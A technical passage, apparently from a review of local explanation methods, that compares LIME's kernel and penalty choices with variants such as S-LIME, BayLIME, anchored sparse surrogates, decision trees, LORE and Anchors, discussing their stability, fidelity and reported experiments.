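The two distances have different scales. With 20 on/off features, the L2 distance between the original and a copy with $m$ patches missing is $\sqrt{m}$, which ranges from 0 to about 4.5. The cosine distance is $1 - \sqrt{1 - m/20}$, which never exceeds 1. When half the patches are missing, the cosine distance is 0.29 and the weight is about 0.50, the same as for the four-word review with two words deleted.

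The table shows the results of applying the package's kernel to 1,000 copies of an image with 20 patches. The last column gives the approximate factor by which a ridge penalty of 1 multiplies the coefficients, averaged over the random draws.

| Distance | Width | Weight with half the patches missing | Ridge factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine (image default) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| L2 | 5 | 0.82 | 0.995 |
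| L2 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.75 |
| L2 | 0.5 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.001 |
| L2 | 0.25 | 2 × 10⁻³⁵ | below 0.000001 |

At the default setting, ridge shrinks each coefficient by less than 1%. Garreau and Mardaoui's image experiments, which used cosine distance, also suggest that the penalty has little effect, since LIME's coefficients matched formulas that assume no penalty.

Tan and colleagues also explained the classifications that DistilBERT, a language model, gave to 100 film reviews, and again found an R² near zero for LIME at a width of 0.25. The default distance for text is also cosine, which keeps the weights moderate, so tiny weights could explain that result only if the experiment departed from the default.

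The diagnosis does apply to images if the user switches the Python package to L2 distance without also widening the kernel. It also applies to tables if the user sets a kernel width well below 1, because each column that leaves its range then multiplies the weight by a small factor. ELI5 warns more generally that neighbourhoods of different sizes can produce opposite explanations.

The penalty can't dominate the fit in this way in the R package or in Captum, because glmnet and scikit-learn's LASSO rescale the weights before fitting, whereas scikit-learn's ridge regression does not. Even after rescaling, if one copy has nearly all the weight, the explanation depends on which copy that is. The R package stops with an error and suggests a wider kernel only when every altered copy has a weight of exactly zero.

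## Experiments on linear surrogates: finding the right features and giving the same answer twice

Users of LIME mainly need it to list the features that the black-box model relies on, and to return the same list when run again on the same input. Researchers test whether it finds the right features by explaining models whose important features they already know, and test whether the list stays the same by repeating the explanation with new random samples.

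### LIME's recall test

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds the right features. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees to separate positive from negative reviews, using 2,000 reviews of books and 2,000 of DVDs. Each model used at most ten features for any one review, so they knew what a correct explanation would contain. For each of the 400 test reviews in a set, LIME drew 15,000 samples and picked ten words. They measured recall, the share of the features the model used that appeared in the explanation.

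LIME's average recall was above 90% for both kinds of model on both sets of reviews. A greedy method, which repeatedly removes the word that contributes most to the prediction, did much worse on the trees. Removing a single word often didn't change a tree's prediction. LIME deletes many words at once, so it can detect words that matter only in combination.

This is an easy test for a linear surrogate. A logistic regression adds up word weights before converting the total into a probability, so the surrogate has almost the right form. Both black-box models also worked directly on words, whereas a neural network may use features that no list of words describes well. The trees were harder, but a linear surrogate misses a word in a tree only if the word's average effect is close to zero, as in an exclusive-or.

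The scoring was also lenient, because recall penalises missing features but not superfluous ones. If a model used six words for a review, an explanation with those six and four irrelevant words scored 100%. The signs and sizes of the coefficients did not count. The result therefore shows that K-LASSO can find a short list of important words when one exists, but not how another penalty would have done.

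*On the Art and Science of Machine Learning Explanations* (2018) reports a less favourable case. The black-box model was a gradient boosting machine (a sum of many small trees) trained on data simulated from a known formula, and the surrogate was a linear model with LASSO selection. For a prediction at the 10th percentile, the surrogate fitted adequately and the few features it selected looked reasonable. For a prediction at the 90th percentile, the R² was rather poor and the largest contribution came from a column of pure noise. The black-box model may have learned to use that column, so the surrogate was not necessarily wrong, but the low R² was a reason to distrust it.

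### S-LIME: testing each choice before accepting it

After all features are scaled to the same variance, each step of the LASSO path adds the feature most correlated with the remaining error. If two features are nearly tied, a new set of samples can reverse their order, which may change every later step.

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, test for such near-ties. Let $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$ be the two largest covariances, both made positive, from $n$ samples. Each is an average of products, one product per sample. Let $s^2$ be the variance, across samples, of the difference between the two products. The gap $\hat c_1 - \hat c_2$ then has a variance of $s^2/n$. A repeat of the whole procedure would produce its own gap with the same variance, so the two gaps differ with a variance of $2s^2/n$. S-LIME accepts the leading feature only if

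$$\hat c_1 - \hat c_2 > z_\alpha \sqrt{\frac{2 s^2}{n}},$$

where $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a 5% chance that a repeat would reverse the order. If the gap is too small, S-LIME computes how many samples it needs,

$$n' = n \left(\frac{z_\alpha}{z}\right)^2, \qquad z = \frac{\hat c_1 - \hat c_2}{\sqrt{2s^2/n}},$$

draws them and starts the path again.

For example, with a gap of 0.01, $s = 0.2$ and 1,000 samples, the threshold is 0.015, so the test fails and S-LIME calculates that it needs about 2,200 samples. With a gap of 0.005 it would need about 8,700, because halving the gap quadruples the number. If two features are equally important, no number is large enough, so the user has to set a maximum. At the maximum, S-LIME runs the path once more without testing.

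Zhou and colleagues measured stability with the Jaccard index, which is 1 when two lists contain the same features. They averaged it over all pairs among 20 runs, separately for the first one, two, three, four and five features. The table gives results for one tumour that a forest of 500 trees classified and one intensive-care patient for whom a recurrent neural network predicted sepsis.

| Features compared | Tumour, LIME | Tumour, S-LIME | Sepsis, LIME | Sepsis, S-LIME |
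|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 1 | 0.61 | 1.0 | 0.37 | 1.0 |
| First 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.29 | 1.0 |
| First 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| First 4 | 0.66 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| First 5 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1.0 |

For the tumour, LIME always found the same three leading features but sometimes swapped the first two. The sepsis model had 600 features (25 measurements at each of 24 hours), and LIME's lists of five features usually had only about two in common.

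A Jaccard score can be high even when a feature is chosen by chance. Zhou and colleagues also explained a known formula with five inputs, whose slopes at the chosen point are about 18, 11, 11, 5.2 and 5. For the first four features, LIME scored 0.79 and S-LIME scored 1.0. LIME was probably choosing between the fourth and fifth inputs at random, since 0.79 is the score that results if half of the 20 runs choose each one. Of the 190 pairs of runs, 100 then disagree, and each of those pairs shares three features out of five, so the average is $(90 + 100 \times 0.6)/190 = 0.79$.

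However, the comparison gave S-LIME a large advantage. LIME always used 1,000 samples, while S-LIME could use up to 10,000 for the tumour and the formula, and up to 100,000 for the sepsis patients. LIME with 100,000 samples might have been just as stable. S-LIME is useful because it determines when to stop sampling, which a user can't easily know in advance.

These tests also don't show which penalty to use, since both methods selected features with LASSO. Zhou and colleagues argue that LASSO contributes to the instability because it tends to select irrelevant features early on the regularization path. But they point out that a similar test works for forward selection, the LIME Python package's default for short explanations.

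### Stable explanations that fit badly

Visani and colleagues also regard random sampling as the main source of LIME's instability. One remedy they describe is to fit the surrogate to nearby training data instead of random samples. The explanation is then the same every time, but it can be a poor approximation where training data are scarce.

*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) measured stability and fidelity together for several samplers. They trained three types of neural network on each of six tabular datasets and explained 100 inputs per dataset, with ten random seeds. Their stability test added a little noise to the input and compared the top five features before and after, so it measured both sampling error and real differences between neighbouring inputs. LIME's average Jaccard index was 0.88, far better than in the sepsis example. GLIME, which draws nearby samples directly instead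 of reweighting distant ones, scored 0.90.

Neither method fitted well. Both had an average R² of 0.50. For one network trained on breast cancer data, LIME had a Jaccard index of 0.90 but an R² of only 0.24. For a network that classified forest cover, LIME had a low Jaccard index (0.31) and an R² close to zero (0.03).

ABLE's surrogates are logistic regressions, so they are still linear in the log-odds. ABLE fits them to pairs of points that lie just on either side of the black-box model's decision boundary. To find such a pair, it changes a nearby point slightly until the predicted class flips, then changes the changed point until the class flips back. The best version had an average R² of 0.91 with 150 pairs, while the baselines typically used 5,000 samples.

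Khadka and colleagues evaluated each baseline on samples from its own neighbourhood, so the difference between 0.50 and 0.91 is not a fair measure of the improvement. LIME's neighbourhood may have been larger and harder to fit. ABLE also changed both the samples and the type of regression at once, so the experiment can't show what a different penalty would have done. Three of ABLE's four versions need the black-box model's gradients, while LIME does not.

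### BayLIME and G-LIME: adding prior information

Another way to stabilise an explanation is to add information to the fit that does not depend on the random samples. A ridge penalty does this crudely, since it corresponds to a prior belief that every coefficient is close to zero. *BayLIME* (2020) replaces the ridge fit with Bayesian linear regression, which lets the user choose a different prior.

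The regression has three settings. The vector $\mu_0$ holds the coefficients expected beforehand, $\lambda$ expresses confidence in them, and $\alpha$ expresses how precisely the outputs follow a linear model. For uncorrelated features, the standard formula gives

$$w_j = \frac{\lambda\,\mu_{0,j} + \alpha s\, b_j}{\lambda + \alpha s},$$

where $b_j$ is the least-squares coefficient and $s$ is the feature's sum of squares around its mean. The result is a weighted average of the prior and the evidence. With $\mu_0 = 0$ it is ridge regression with a penalty of $\lambda/\alpha$.

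BayLIME has three versions. Without prior knowledge, $\mu_0$ is zero and the algorithm estimates $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ from the samples, which amounts to ridge regression with an automatically chosen penalty. If the black-box model is exactly linear, the estimated scatter and the shrinkage are both zero. With partial prior knowledge, the user supplies $\mu_0$ and $\lambda$, and the algorithm estimates only $\alpha$. With full prior knowledge, the user supplies $\mu_0$, $\lambda$ and $\alpha$.

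For the dog photograph, suppose an earlier analysis suggested a coefficient of 0.20 for the head, while 1,000 new copies give 0.40. With $\lambda/\alpha = 250$, the two values count equally and the combined coefficient is 0.30. This halves the random variation between runs, because half of the answer no longer depends on the samples. With 10,000 copies, the coefficient rises to 0.38.

This stability comes from the prior even when the prior is wrong, so a test of BayLIME has to measure accuracy as well as repeatability, and ideally include some wrong priors.

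G-LIME, another variant in the survey by Knab and colleagues, uses global priors, which are information about the black-box model's behaviour beyond the input being explained. It combines them with an elastic net, whose squared penalty can pull each coefficient towards its global value instead of towards zero. This should help when the model behaves similarly everywhere, but it could mislead when the input is unusual, which may be why someone wants an explanation.

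### Sparse explanations that must match the prediction

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) add a constraint instead of a penalty or a prior, requiring explanations to be short and to reproduce the prediction. LIME's explanations can be short but usually don't reproduce the prediction, while KernelSHAP's full set of values adds up to the prediction but is seldom short.

They code each interpretable feature as +1 or −1 and scale the black-box model's outputs to lie between −1 and 1. A surrogate $w$ may have at most K non-zero coefficients, including the intercept, and must satisfy $w \cdot x = f(x)$ at the input $x$, a condition they call anchoring. In their example, a bank offers a customer a loan at 8%, and the explanation is that a low debt ratio takes off 3 percentage points and a short credit history adds 11.

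They judge such a surrogate by two errors:

$$F(w) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac14\big(w\cdot z - f(z)\big)^2\Big], \qquad R(w) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac14\big(f(z) - f(x)\big)^2 \,\Big|\, w \cdot z = w \cdot x\Big].$$

$F$ is the usual fidelity error, averaged over random samples $z$. The relevance error $R$ uses only samples for which the surrogate gives the same value as for $x$, and measures how much the black-box model's output differs among them. For a yes/no classifier, $R$ is the probability that an input with the same surrogate value as $x$ is classified differently. If the surrogate explains a loan approval by income and debt ratio, a relevance error of 0.02 means that the classifier would refuse 2% of applicants with the same surrogate value as the approved applicant.

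Finding the explanation with the smallest relevance error is intractable for neural networks in general, so Koriche and colleagues minimise the fidelity error instead. They justify this with a bound. Each feature of a sample keeps its original value with probability $1/(1+e^{-\sigma})$, independently of the others, so a larger $\sigma$ means samples closer to $x$. For any anchored surrogate with at most K non-zero coefficients,

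$$R(w) \le (1 + e^{-\sigma})^K\, F(w).$$

To prove this, let $A$ be the set of samples with $w \cdot z = w \cdot x$. Because of anchoring, the surrogate predicts exactly $f(x)$ for all of them, so the relevance error is a quarter of the surrogate's average squared error within $A$. The average squared error within $A$ can't exceed the total error $F$ divided by the probability of $A$. $A$ includes every sample that matches $x$ on the K selected features, and a sample matches with probability at least $(1+e^{-\sigma})^{-K}$.

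For K = 5, the factor in the bound is 32 when all samples are equally likely ($\sigma = 0$), 4.8 at $\sigma = 1$ and 1.3 at $\sigma = 3$. A low fidelity error guarantees a low relevance error, but an explanation with a low relevance error can still fit badly elsewhere.

The "not bad" classifier shows how fidelity error and relevance error differ. Let its output be 1 if both words are present and −1 otherwise, with all four combinations equally likely. Ordinary least squares gives an intercept of −½ and two coefficients of ½. It predicts ½ for the original text instead of 1, and its fidelity error is 1/16. The best anchored surrogate has an intercept of −⅓ and two coefficients of ⅔. It predicts the original output exactly, but its fidelity error is higher, at 1/12. Both surrogates have a relevance error of zero because the output is always 1 when both words are present.

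#### Two ways to find the surrogate

Minimizing the fidelity error turns the problem into best-subset selection with one extra condition. The first method is mixed-integer programming, which gives each feature an on/off variable and searches over these variables and the coefficients together. The solver avoids checking every combination by discarding groups of them that can't beat the best solution found so far. If it finishes, its answer is provably the best for those samples.

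The second method, iterative hard thresholding, is faster. It starts with an intercept equal to $f(x)$ and no other coefficients. Each round moves the coefficients a small step in the direction that reduces the error, then replaces them with the nearest set that has at most K non-zero values and still reproduces $f(x)$. The theoretical guarantee is loose, allowing a fidelity error around 500 times the optimum at K = 5 and $\sigma = 1$, before the factor for relevance applies. In practice, the method nearly matched the exact solver.

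#### The comparison with LIME and MAPLE

Koriche and colleagues trained neural networks on 16 tabular datasets with between 12 and 1,652 binary features, and explained ten predictions from each. Every method received the same 5,000 samples, with K = 5 and $\sigma = 1$. Besides LIME, they tested MAPLE. It weights each sample by how often a random forest puts it in the same leaf as the input, then fits a linear model to all features.

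MAPLE exceeded the length limit, averaging 598 non-zero coefficients on the largest dataset, and failed to match the prediction in 84% of cases. LIME kept to five coefficients but failed to match the prediction in all 160 cases. Its average gap from the prediction ranged from 0.03 on one dataset to 0.78 on another, on a scale where the two classes are 2 apart.

The table gives errors on new samples for the exact solver and LIME. Lower is better.

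| Dataset | Fidelity error, exact | Fidelity error, LIME | Relevance error, exact | Relevance error, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Approval | 0.107 | 0.108 | 0.007 | 0.043 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.106 | 0.095 | 0.070 | 0.137 |
| Adult (income) | 0.152 | 0.144 | 0.094 | 0.136 |
| Nomao (place records) | 0.227 | 0.190 | 0.225 | 0.405 |
| Medical Charges | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
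| Cancer drug response | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.038 | 0.047 |

LIME had the lower fidelity error on 14 of the 16 datasets. Koriche and colleagues say this is because LIME's surrogate, unlike theirs, does not have to match the prediction being explained. When their solver finishes, no surrogate of the same length that matches the prediction can fit the samples better, so LIME can achieve a lower error only by missing the prediction. Consistent with this, LIME's advantage in fidelity tended to be larger when its surrogate was further from the prediction (correlation 0.92). Even without the constraint, LIME fitted worse than the exact solver in 56 of the 160 cases.

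The argument is incomplete for the larger datasets. The solver had a two-minute limit, and for datasets with at least 149 features it proved its answer optimal in only two of 60 cases. In the other 58, LIME might have done better partly because the solver had not found the best anchored surrogate.

On relevance, LIME did worse on 15 datasets and tied on Medical Charges. Its error was typically 1.3 times that of the exact solver. The individual ratios are uncertain, because each dataset had only ten predictions and their errors varied widely, but the direction is consistent. On the four datasets where Koriche and colleagues varied the sample size, LIME had higher relevance errors even with 100,000 samples than the anchored methods had with 100.

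They conclude that an unanchored explanation is less informative about the prediction, however much data it uses. The definition of relevance error does not quite support this. The intercept appears on both sides of $w \cdot z = w \cdot x$ and cancels, so shifting the intercept of LIME's surrogate until it matched the prediction would not change its relevance error. Apart from chance cancellations among the coefficients, relevance depends only on which features the explanation includes. LIME's higher error therefore means it selected less suitable features, and anchoring seems to help by influencing the selection.

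The experiment can't confirm this because it includes neither an exact solver without anchoring nor a version of LIME with anchoring. It also doesn't test LASSO. Koriche and colleagues describe LIME as selecting features with LASSO, but they ran it with its default settings, which for five features use forward selection and a ridge fit.

Relevance error also doesn't measure whether the coefficients describe what happens when a feature changes, which is their main purpose. An explanation that lists both features of an exclusive-or has a relevance error of zero for any non-zero coefficients, even though they can't describe the effect of changing one feature. A user who asks which facts were enough for the decision would want a low relevance error, but one who asks what would happen if a fact changed would need a low fidelity error near the input.

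The samples are partly unrealistic. Each column becomes several on/off features, such as four income ranges, and the sampling flips each feature independently, so a sampled applicant can belong to two income ranges or to none.

### How many queries an explanation needs

LASSO should have its greatest advantage when queries to the black-box model are scarce. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, use information theory to work out how few queries can be enough. They treat the correct explanation as a message and each query as one use of a noisy channel that carries limited information about it.

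Suppose that exactly $k$ of $d$ features matter. There are $\binom{d}{k}$ possible sets, so identifying the right one takes $\log_2 \binom{d}{k}$ bits, or roughly $k \log_2(d/k)$. If one query provides at most $C$ bits, the number of queries $T$ must satisfy

$$T > \frac{k}{C} \log_2\frac{d}{k}.$$

With fewer queries than the channel's capacity requires, no method can reliably find the set, however clever its regression. For a dense explanation, which needs a value for every feature, Karakaya and Ercetin derive

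$$T > \frac{d}{C}\log_2\frac{B}{\delta},$$

where $B$ is the largest possible size of a coefficient and $\delta$ is the desired precision.

If six of an image's 72 patches matter, there are about 156 million possible sets of six, so the sparse explanation takes 27 bits. The dense explanation, which measures all 72 coefficients with $B/\delta = 100$, takes about 478 bits. Doubling the number of patches adds about six bits to the sparse explanation but doubles the number of bits for the dense one.

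Part of this difference arises because the sparse bound covers only which features are relevant, while the dense bound also covers feature values. Adding values for the six relevant patches at the same precision would bring the sparse total to about 67 bits, still only a seventh of the dense total. Sparsity therefore saves queries, but fewer than the two formulas suggest.

The bounds also depend on noise, which for a deterministic black-box model is mostly the part of its behaviour that a linear surrogate can't represent. Karakaya and Ercetin model this misfit as random Gaussian noise, which they describe as the worst case for capacity, so a threshold calculated this way can be higher than the number of queries a deterministic model requires.

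Karakaya and Ercetin conclude that the absolute-value penalty explains why LIME succeeds where dense regressions such as KernelSHAP do not have enough queries. This may be true of LIME as published, but by default the LIME Python package selects features without LASSO and fits a ridge regression. For longer lists, it fits all the features and keeps those with the largest coefficients, which is close to the procedure Karakaya and Ercetin use to represent KernelSHAP. The SHAP package, by contrast, selects features with LASSO by default. The bounds favour methods that look for a short list of features, and LASSO is only one of these methods.

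### Ridge against LASSO on the same samples

Karakaya and Ercetin make one direct comparison of ridge and LASSO on the same samples. S-LIME's experiments use LASSO for both methods being compared, and Koriche and colleagues compare LIME's ridge fit with anchored surrogates. Tan and colleagues compare LIME's ridge fit with an unpenalised one and find similar stability at kernel widths of 1 and 5.

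The direct comparison uses simulated outputs instead of those of a trained black-box model. A few features have true coefficients of +1 or −1, and the rest have coefficients of zero. Random on/off masks determine which features are present in each query, and there are fewer queries than features. Both regressions receive the same masks and outputs. A regression succeeds only if the features with its $k$ largest coefficients are exactly those with nonzero true coefficients.

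When the only disturbance was random noise, LASSO still found the right set of features at noise levels where ridge failed. The second version of the test replaced the noise with interactions between pairs of features. A linear surrogate has no terms for these interactions, and neither penalty can make up for the missing terms. LASSO kept its advantage while the interactions were weak, but both methods often failed once the interactions were about as strong as the features' separate effects, and neither was reliable when they were somewhat weaker.

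The design favours LASSO because the true model is sparse, the relevant features all have equally strong effects, and the test uses the correct $k$. These conditions matter. In Tibshirani's 1996 simulations, ridge predicted better than LASSO when every feature had a small effect. Exact recovery is also a strict criterion, since an explanation with five of six features correct counts as a complete failure. The sizes of the coefficients don't affect the result.

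A second simulation compares LASSO, least squares and an exhaustive search when two of twelve features are relevant. The exhaustive search needed the fewest queries to find the right pair reliably, followed by LASSO and then least squares. LASSO therefore exploits sparsity only partly, which is consistent with the argument for exact selection when there are few enough features.

Karakaya and Ercetin also vary the number of patches in a photograph, using a simulated model that adds up the brightness of a face. With 300 queries, the explanation located the face well when there were far fewer than 150 patches and failed as the number approached 300. They present this as a limit on any method. But their text describes the surrogate as a ridge regression (the figure's caption calls it LASSO), and a dense regression such as ridge would be expected to fail near 300 patches anyway, because it then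 has as many unknown coefficients as queries.

These results apply most directly when queries are few. LIME draws 5,000 samples by default, which is many for a text of thirty words, so the choice between ridge and LASSO should matter much less there for finding the right features. Captum draws only 25 by default, which is few for an image with dozens of patches. Its default model, LASSO, is a sensible choice for such an image if only a few patches matter, although 25 queries may still be too few to identify them.

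## Experiments with decision trees, rules and curved surrogates

More samples and a well-chosen penalty can make a linear surrogate more stable, but they don't let it represent an effect that depends on two features together. Trees, rules and curved functions can represent such effects, yet few researchers have tried them. In their survey, Knab and colleagues tabulate 48 variants of LIME, 31 of which change the sampling. In the text, they name only 11 that replace the surrogate. Five of those use decision trees or forests, and two use the Cox model, a survival model still based on a weighted sum of features. The other four use a quadratic function, a spline, a graph of related features and a set of logical rules. Anchors, the best-known rule method, is not among the 11 because they list it under changes in training.

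### Fitting a tree around one input

A regression tree sorts the perturbed samples into groups with yes/no questions and predicts the average black-box output in each group, called a leaf. The usual fitting method is greedy, which means that at each step it picks the question that reduces the squared error most, without looking ahead. Suppose a share $p$ of the copies contain a feature, their average output is $m_1$, and the average of the others is $m_0$. Splitting on that feature reduces the mean squared error by

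$$p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)^2.$$

If every feature is present in half the copies, the tree's best first split is on the feature with the largest difference between the average predictions with and without it. For images with a wide kernel, that difference is also LIME's coefficient, so the tree first splits on the feature with the longest bar in the linear explanation. The two surrogates diverge only from the second split on, because a tree can split on different features in different branches.

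A decision tree can reproduce AND with two splits, where the output is 1 only if both features are present. The first split, on one of the features, explains a third of the variance. The output is always 0 when that feature is absent and otherwise depends only on the other feature, so one more split makes the tree exact. The linear surrogate's R² is 2/3.

The greedy method fails on exclusive-or at the first step because neither feature changes the average output on its own, so splitting on either one does not reduce the error. A tree of depth two can still represent the function exactly. After a first split on either feature, the output in each branch depends only on the other, and a second round of splits gives four leaves with outputs of 0, 1, 1 and 0.

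With only two features, a program that keeps splitting even without any gain will find this tree. If there are also eight irrelevant features, sampling noise decides which of the ten splits comes first, and a depth-two tree has about a one in five chance of starting with a relevant feature. Otherwise its R² stays near zero, like the linear surrogate's. Trying all ten first splits would solve this with little computation, since each needs nine trial splits in each of its two branches, or 180 in all.

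Trees do badly on the functions that linear surrogates fit best. Suppose ten binary features each add the same amount to the output, independently of one another. A linear surrogate fits this function exactly with ten coefficients and an intercept. Each level of a tree accounts for only one more feature, or a tenth of the variance, so a tree of depth three, with eight leaves, has an R² of 0.3. An exact tree would need 1,024 leaves.

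### Reading a local tree

For numerical columns, LIME fixes its ranges beforehand and then draws random values from them. Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) point out in *bLIMEy* ("build LIME yourself") that this adds randomness. Their framework lets users choose the interpretable features, the sampling method and the surrogate separately. If the program samples real values first, a tree can use the black-box model's outputs to set the ranges.

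*FAT Forensics* (Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and Flach, 2019) describes a way to explain predictions on tabular data with a decision tree. The method generates samples with MixUp, which blends rows of data, and chooses them so that both predicted classes appear. It then fits a tree to the black-box model's predictions for these samples. The explanation is the list of conditions on the path from the top of the tree to the leaf that contains the input.

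The bLIMEy paper compares a tree and a linear model as surrogates for a random forest on the "two moons" data, in which two classes, red and blue, form interlocking crescents. A ridge regression around one chosen point gives a coefficient of −1.10 to the horizontal coordinate and 0.69 to the vertical one. This linear model describes a steady change from red to blue in one direction, and it would put part of the red crescent on the blue side. The tree instead classifies a point as blue if its horizontal coordinate is at most 0.265 or its vertical coordinate is above 0.609. It classifies a point as red if its vertical coordinate is at most 0.609 and its horizontal coordinate is between 0.295 and 0.528.

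The tree clearly follows the crescents better. But Sokol and colleagues picked the point carefully to show the difference, and they compare pictures instead of fidelity scores. The linear surrogate has three numbers to fit, while the tree has several thresholds and a value for every leaf. The ridge regression also uses raw coordinates, whereas LIME's default for tables would have divided them into ranges.

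### LIMEtree: one tree for several classes

A linear surrogate explains one class at a time. If an image classifier gives similar probabilities to two breeds of dog, the user gets two separate lists of coefficients and has to reconcile them. *LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) fits a single tree that predicts the probabilities of several classes at once, so the same splits explain all of them. It starts with a tree of depth one and adds a level at a time until the fit reaches the user's target. The user can view the whole tree, rank the features, read off a rule, ask what would happen if a patch of the image were missing, or look for the smallest change that leads to another class.

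Their example of a husky shows why a tree might help. The network Inception v3 gives the photograph an 83% probability of "Eskimo dog". LIME divides it into 11 patches and gives two neighbouring patches the largest coefficients, 0.41 and 0.33. With only the first patch visible, the probability is already 77%, and adding the second raises it to 81%. The second patch's coefficient averages over many copies of the photograph, including many without the first patch, where the second matters more. A tree could show the second patch's effect separately for copies with and without the first.

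Changing the fill colour made a larger difference. By default, LIME fills each hidden patch with its average colour, which leaves outlines and much of the background recognisable. When Sokol and Flach used black instead, the probability of "Eskimo dog" with only the first patch visible fell from 77% to 9%. With black fill, any surrogate, whether a tree or a linear model, would be fitted to different predictions.

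Sokol and Flach also describe a way to give a tree "perfect fidelity". For each leaf, the program takes the image in that leaf with the fewest hidden patches, runs the black-box model on it, and replaces the leaf's average with the model's output. This works if each combination of visible patches corresponds to exactly one image, but not for the ranges LIME uses for tabular data, because many different values fall into the same range.

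The guarantee covers only one image per leaf. With 11 patches there are 2,048 possible images, and a tree with eight leaves is certain to match the black-box model on only eight of them. On the other samples, the change cannot reduce the squared error, because the average already minimises it. The guarantee is still useful for rules and counterfactuals, which refer to those eight images.

### LORE: a rule and ways to reverse it

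Riccardo Guidotti and colleagues introduced LORE in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018). LORE generates samples with a genetic algorithm, which starts with copies of the input, then repeatedly combines and randomly alters them for ten generations, favouring copies close to the original. One population contains inputs that the black-box model classifies like the original, and another contains inputs that it classifies differently. LORE trains a decision tree on both populations, so the tree has examples from both sides of the decision boundary even if random changes would rarely cross it.

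LORE's distance measure has to handle both categories and numbers. According to the survey *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), it counts mismatches between categories, computes the ordinary distance between rescaled numbers, and takes a weighted sum of the two.

LORE then fits a decision tree and extracts two kinds of rule from it. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan. The path to the applicant's leaf might be "income at most 30,000 and debt above 5,000, so refuse". A nearby leaf with the opposite decision might give the counterfactual "debt at most 5,000, so grant". A linear explanation would show that debt counts against the applicant, but not how much of it they would have to repay.

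However, the thresholds come from the tree, which may misrepresent the black-box model, so an applicant should check that the model approves the changed application before acting on the advice. In *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018), LORE's developers write that rules are easier to follow than LIME's coefficients, but they base this on examples, not user tests.

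### Anchors: rules that state where they apply

An anchor is a rule whose conditions are nearly always enough for the black-box model to make the same prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, define two quantities for a rule $A$ that holds for the input $x$:

$$\text{precision}(A) = P\big(f(z) = f(x) \mid A \text{ holds for } z\big), \qquad \text{coverage}(A) = P\big(A \text{ holds for } z\big),$$

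where $z$ is a perturbed sample and $f$ is the class that the black-box model predicts. Precision measures how reliable the rule is, and coverage measures how often it applies. The method looks for the rule with the highest coverage among those with a precision of at least 0.95.

The samples differ from LIME's. For text, the program replaces words with similar words of the same grammatical type, so the sentences stay readable. For images, it keeps the patches named in the rule and covers the rest with another picture. For tables, it keeps the values named in the rule and fills in the others from a row of real data.

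For the "not bad" classifier, suppose each word outside the rule changes with probability one half, and the output is positive only if both "not" and "bad" remain. An empty rule has a precision of 0.25. Requiring only one of these words raises the precision to 0.5, and requiring both raises it to 1, with a coverage of 0.25. Adding "This" would halve the coverage without improving the precision, so the search stops at the two words.

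Real precisions are unknown, and estimating them for every possible rule would take too many queries. The search builds rules one condition at a time:

1. It extends each current rule by every condition that the input satisfies.
2. It spends its queries on the close contests. At each step it samples from the rule that looks best and from the rival that could still turn out to be better, until the difference is small enough to ignore. This is a bandit algorithm, named after the gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines.
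3. It keeps the ten most precise rules and extends them in the next round. Keeping several candidates is called beam search.
4. When a rule looks precise enough, it draws more samples until it is confident that the true precision is above or below 0.95.
5. It returns the qualifying rule with the highest coverage, and drops any candidate that already covers less than the best rule found so far.

A rule with a true precision of only 0.95 would pass 59 samples without an exception less than 5% of the time, so it takes about that many samples to be fairly confident that a rule's precision is higher. The program needs more samples if there are exceptions, and it has to examine many rules. Ribeiro and colleagues report that their explanations took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

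Exclusive-or is also difficult for this search. For an input with both features present, the empty rule and the two one-feature rules all have a precision of 0.5, so neither feature looks useful alone. With ten features, the program keeps all ten one-feature rules and finds the right pair in the next round, but with 72 patches, it keeps a relevant patch in the first round only about a quarter of the time.

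### What a rule says and what it leaves out

A linear surrogate makes a prediction for every input, even where it is badly wrong, and its coefficients don't show where it stops being useful. A reader who learns that "not" has a positive coefficient in "This movie is not bad" may expect the same in a review that says "not good". An anchor is a rule with explicit conditions, so one that requires both "not" and "bad" makes no prediction about a review missing either word.

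Ribeiro and colleagues tested how well simulated users could predict a black-box model's output for new rows from explanations. They used three datasets, on income, reoffending and loans, and three black-box models for each. Users with anchors were right between 93% and 99.7% of the time on rows where the anchors applied. Users who applied LIME's linear explanation to every row were right between 66% and 81% of the time.

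The anchors applied to only 1% to 29% of rows, though, whereas this user answered for all of them. For a fairer comparison, Ribeiro and colleagues simulated another user who answered only when the linear surrogate's probability was above a threshold. They set the threshold with the test data so that LIME matched the anchors' precision. LIME then covered more rows in five of the nine cases, and anchors covered more in the other four. Nobody could set the threshold this way in practice, because the right value varied from 67% to 91%. The linear surrogates therefore contained about as much usable information as the rules, but users could not tell when to rely on it.

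An anchor also leaves out information that a linear explanation gives. It lists conditions that are enough for a prediction, but other conditions may be enough too. If either "superb" or "wonderful" makes a review positive, an anchor for a review with both words needs only one of them, and a reader might think the other has no effect. An anchor doesn't show how large an effect is or what happens when a condition fails.

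Rules become long near a decision boundary. In one example, the black-box model gave a man a 57% probability of earning more than $50,000. His anchor needed nine of his twelve attributes, including his country, race and age range, and would apply to hardly anyone else. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a linear explanation may be better for such cases. The Alan Turing Institute adds that Anchors must divide numerical columns into ranges, which can create arbitrary thresholds. It also notes that Anchors may find no suitable rule if the precision requirement is too strict. A rule that lists every attribute of the input always meets this requirement, but it may be too long to be useful.

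### Quadratic surrogates

A quadratic surrogate keeps the familiar list of coefficients but adds squares and products:

$$g(x) = w_0 + \sum_j w_j x_j + \sum_{j \le k} w_{jk}\, x_j x_k.$$

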